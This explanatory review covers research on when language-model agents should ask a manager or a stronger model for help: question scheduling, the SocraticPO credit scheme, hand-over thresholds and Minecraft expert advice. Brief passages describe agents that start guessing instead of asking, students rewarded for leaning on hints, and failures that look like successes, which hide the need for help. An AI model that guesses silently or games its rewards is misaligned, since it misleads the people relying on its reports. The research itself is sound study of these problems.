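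Deciding whose question to answer first is harder, because it depends on everyone who is waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with a manager who is always available:

| Agent | Penalty per period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, the urgent one. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free to help C.

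Calculating the best plan for many agents takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They calculate each agent's expected cost as if it had the manager to itself, then add the extra cost that each pair of agents causes by sharing. At each step, their policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. In the earlier example, sharing a person who was available half the time added a cost of 2 for two blocked agents with delay penalties of 4 and 1. With a third blocked agent whose penalty is also 1, each of the three pairs adds 2, for a total of 6. This total is exact because, on average, the second agent waits two periods longer than it would alone and the third waits four periods longer. When searches can still succeed, the sum is only an estimate.

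In 864 simulated groups of three or four agents, using the estimate gave costs that averaged 0.07% above the minimum. A policy of always asking the person and never searching averaged 31% above the minimum, and 60% above it when the person was available only a quarter of the time. With 48 agents, the coordinated policy cut costs by 59% compared with always asking.

Most of this saving comes from letting agents search rather than from coordinating them. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy in which each agent weighs searching against asking but ignores the other agents. Compared with this policy, coordination saved only another 1.1% in the small groups but 12.1% with 48 agents, so it becomes worthwhile when one person supervises many agents.

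They then gave procurement tasks to real language-model agents running on gpt-6.1-sol, with a script in place of the manager. The agents made no errors, so only the timing of their questions mattered. Compared with always asking, the coordinated policy saved 27% when the manager was rarely available and searching was cheap, and 11% when searching was expensive. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, it saved nothing, because the best plan was to ask every question. These averages come from only ten groups of tasks per setting and vary a lot. The policy also has to know how often the manager is available. In the simulations, underestimating this by 20 percentage points made it worse on average than the policy that ignored the other agents.

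### Missing facts and missing skills

Opus 4.6 failed 9.3% of the database tasks even when it had all the information, so it lacked the skill to do those. When it had to work out what information was missing and ask for it, its failure rate rose by another 51 percentage points. An agent may ask for help because it lacks skill or because it lacks information, and it needs different help in each case.

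How long a "quick pit stop" can take depends on what the person who wrote the request had in mind. An agent can't learn this from training on other tasks, so even a perfect agent has to ask. It can save the answer to avoid asking the same person twice, but the next person may mean something else. By contrast, if an agent gets a chemistry problem wrong because it compared the wrong quantities, a correction can teach it something that applies to other problems, and it should need fewer corrections as it learns.

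A drop in requests for correction is therefore a good sign. The restaurant student, for example, rightly relied less on its teacher's rules as it improved. But a drop in requests for facts may be a bad sign, because an agent that asks one question per task in HiL-Bench has usually started guessing.

It also matters whom the agent asks. Suppose it has a 20% chance of guessing a missing deadline. The person who set the deadline certainly knows it, but a stronger language model might also have only a 20% chance of guessing it. Under the one-step cost rule, asking the stronger model is then never worthwhile, because it doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer. An agent that knows only that it is unsure can't tell which kind of help to get.

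### A teacher who steps in after a failure

*SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teaching a language model skills it lacks. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, answers science questions. If a checker finds an answer wrong, a teacher explains where the reasoning failed, and the student tries again. The teacher was either the student's own base model or a stronger model with 27 billion parameters, and no person took part. Unlike a certainty threshold, which calls the teacher when the student is unsure, this method calls the teacher when the student is wrong. It therefore catches confident mistakes, but it works only on questions whose answers are already known.

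Giving full credit for corrected answers leaves a student little incentive to answer correctly by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore give a correct first answer 1 point and a correct later answer only the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same batch.

Suppose a batch has ten questions and the student gets six right at first, earning 1 each, for an average of 0.6. The teacher comments on the other four, and the student then gets two of them right, earning 0.6 each. The average over all 14 attempts is 7.2/14, or 0.51. Training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward is above this average, which is 0.49 for an unaided correct answer and only 0.09 for a corrected one. If both earned full credit, each would be 0.43 above the new average.

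The incentive also adjusts as the student improves. If the student gets nine of ten right at first and the tenth after a hint, the corrected answer earns 0.9, which equals the average over all 11 attempts, so training doesn't reinforce that answer.

The table shows average accuracy in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. Before training it was 54.8%, and ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised it to 73.9%.

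| Credit for answers corrected with help | Student's own base model as teacher | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| 20% less for each round of help | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| Average of earlier rewards | 75.0% | 76.2% |

With full credit, the student did worse with a teacher than without one, and worst with the stronger teacher. During training, the student with the stronger teacher quickly got better at using hints but not at answering without them. With reduced credit, the student did better with the stronger teacher than with the weaker one. The gain over ordinary training is only 2.4 points, and Liu and colleagues give no error ranges, but the 5.7-point difference between full and reduced credit with the same teacher is harder to dismiss. The student usually did worse when the teacher could see the correct answer, probably because the hints gave too much away.

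### Handing over to a stronger model

Outside training, nobody can tell the agent that its answer is wrong, so it has to judge for itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can stop partway through an answer and hand the problem to a larger model rather than a person.

As the small model writes, the system keeps updating B, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. It bases this on signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Past answers, marked right or wrong, determine how much each signal counts. If the only alternatives are to hand over now or to finish the answer, the small model should hand over when

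B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the probability that the larger model is right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for an error, T − t is the number of tokens left to write, and κ is the penalty for each of those tokens. The first two terms are the threshold from the one-step rule. The third term raises the threshold early in the answer, when the small model has yet to incur most of the token penalties.

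This rule hands problems over too early because it doesn't account for what the system could learn from a few more words. In Shaikh's simulation, q was 0.9, γ was 0.15, L was 1, and each of the 40 tokens carried a penalty of 0.002. The threshold at the first token was therefore 83%, and the small model, which was right 60% of the time, handed over 62% of problems immediately.

Under a better rule, the model compares handing over now with writing one more token and deciding again. Shaikh calculates this rule backwards from the last token. Because the penalty for another token is small, the model hands over during the answer only if B falls below a threshold that rises from 2% to 8%. At the last token, when there is nothing more to learn, the threshold jumps to 75%.

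| Rule | Handed over | Correct | Computing cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over or finish | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Hand over or write one more token | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |
| Always use the larger model | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |

Shaikh warns against taking this result to mean that the small model makes the larger one better, because the simulation assumes that the larger model does equally well on every problem. In practice, both models tend to fail on the hard ones.

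All of this depends on B being accurate. Suppose the small model's finished answer has a 0.40 probability of being right, but the system estimates 0.80. That is above the 75% threshold, so the system keeps the answer, with an expected loss of 0.60. Handing over would have added a penalty of 0.15 to an expected loss of 0.10, for a total of 0.25, so the misjudgement increases the total expected loss by 0.35. Shaikh proves that at the hand-over-or-finish threshold, the average extra loss is never more than L times the average error in B. Improving the estimate therefore lowers this limit, but a better decision rule can't make up for a bad estimate.

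When Shaikh then made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of problems handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the system didn't request help when a failure looked like a success. A company that tracked only the number of requests might think that its small model had improved.

In a test with real models, a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand tasks over to one with 7 billion. The small model solved 62.3% of 257 short programming tasks alone, and the larger one solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the small model handing over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. Deciding only after the small model had finished took over 40% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. But Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model's take more computation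 to produce, so the real saving is smaller. The test also used a single fixed threshold instead of the better rule from the simulation. The larger model failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no rule for handing over could have helped with those.

### Ten people and a pickaxe

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026), ten human volunteers with experience of the video game Minecraft each advised a language-model agent through 15 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. The agent asked for help after failing the same step more than three times in a row. This trigger doesn't require an estimate of certainty, but it works only if failure is obvious and the agent can try again without harm, which is not the case when it gives a customer the wrong refund.

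On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with help. The help took 79 seconds of a person's time in a task of about 21 minutes. Part of the improvement came from a second language model that questioned the expert and turned the replies into a plan. This model was trained by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions, without people. When experts worked from the agent's raw log instead, the success rate was 68% and they spent 310 seconds.

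Asking later saved the experts' time up to a point. For the stone pickaxe, raising the failure limit from one to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate dropped sharply and the experts' time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds, which Wang, He and Lu take as the minimum human time such tasks need. But much of what the experts supplied was skill that would be just as useful in the next game, such as digging down to find stone. The system adds their advice to the agent's instructions only temporarily and never trains the agent on it, so the next expert may have to repeat it.
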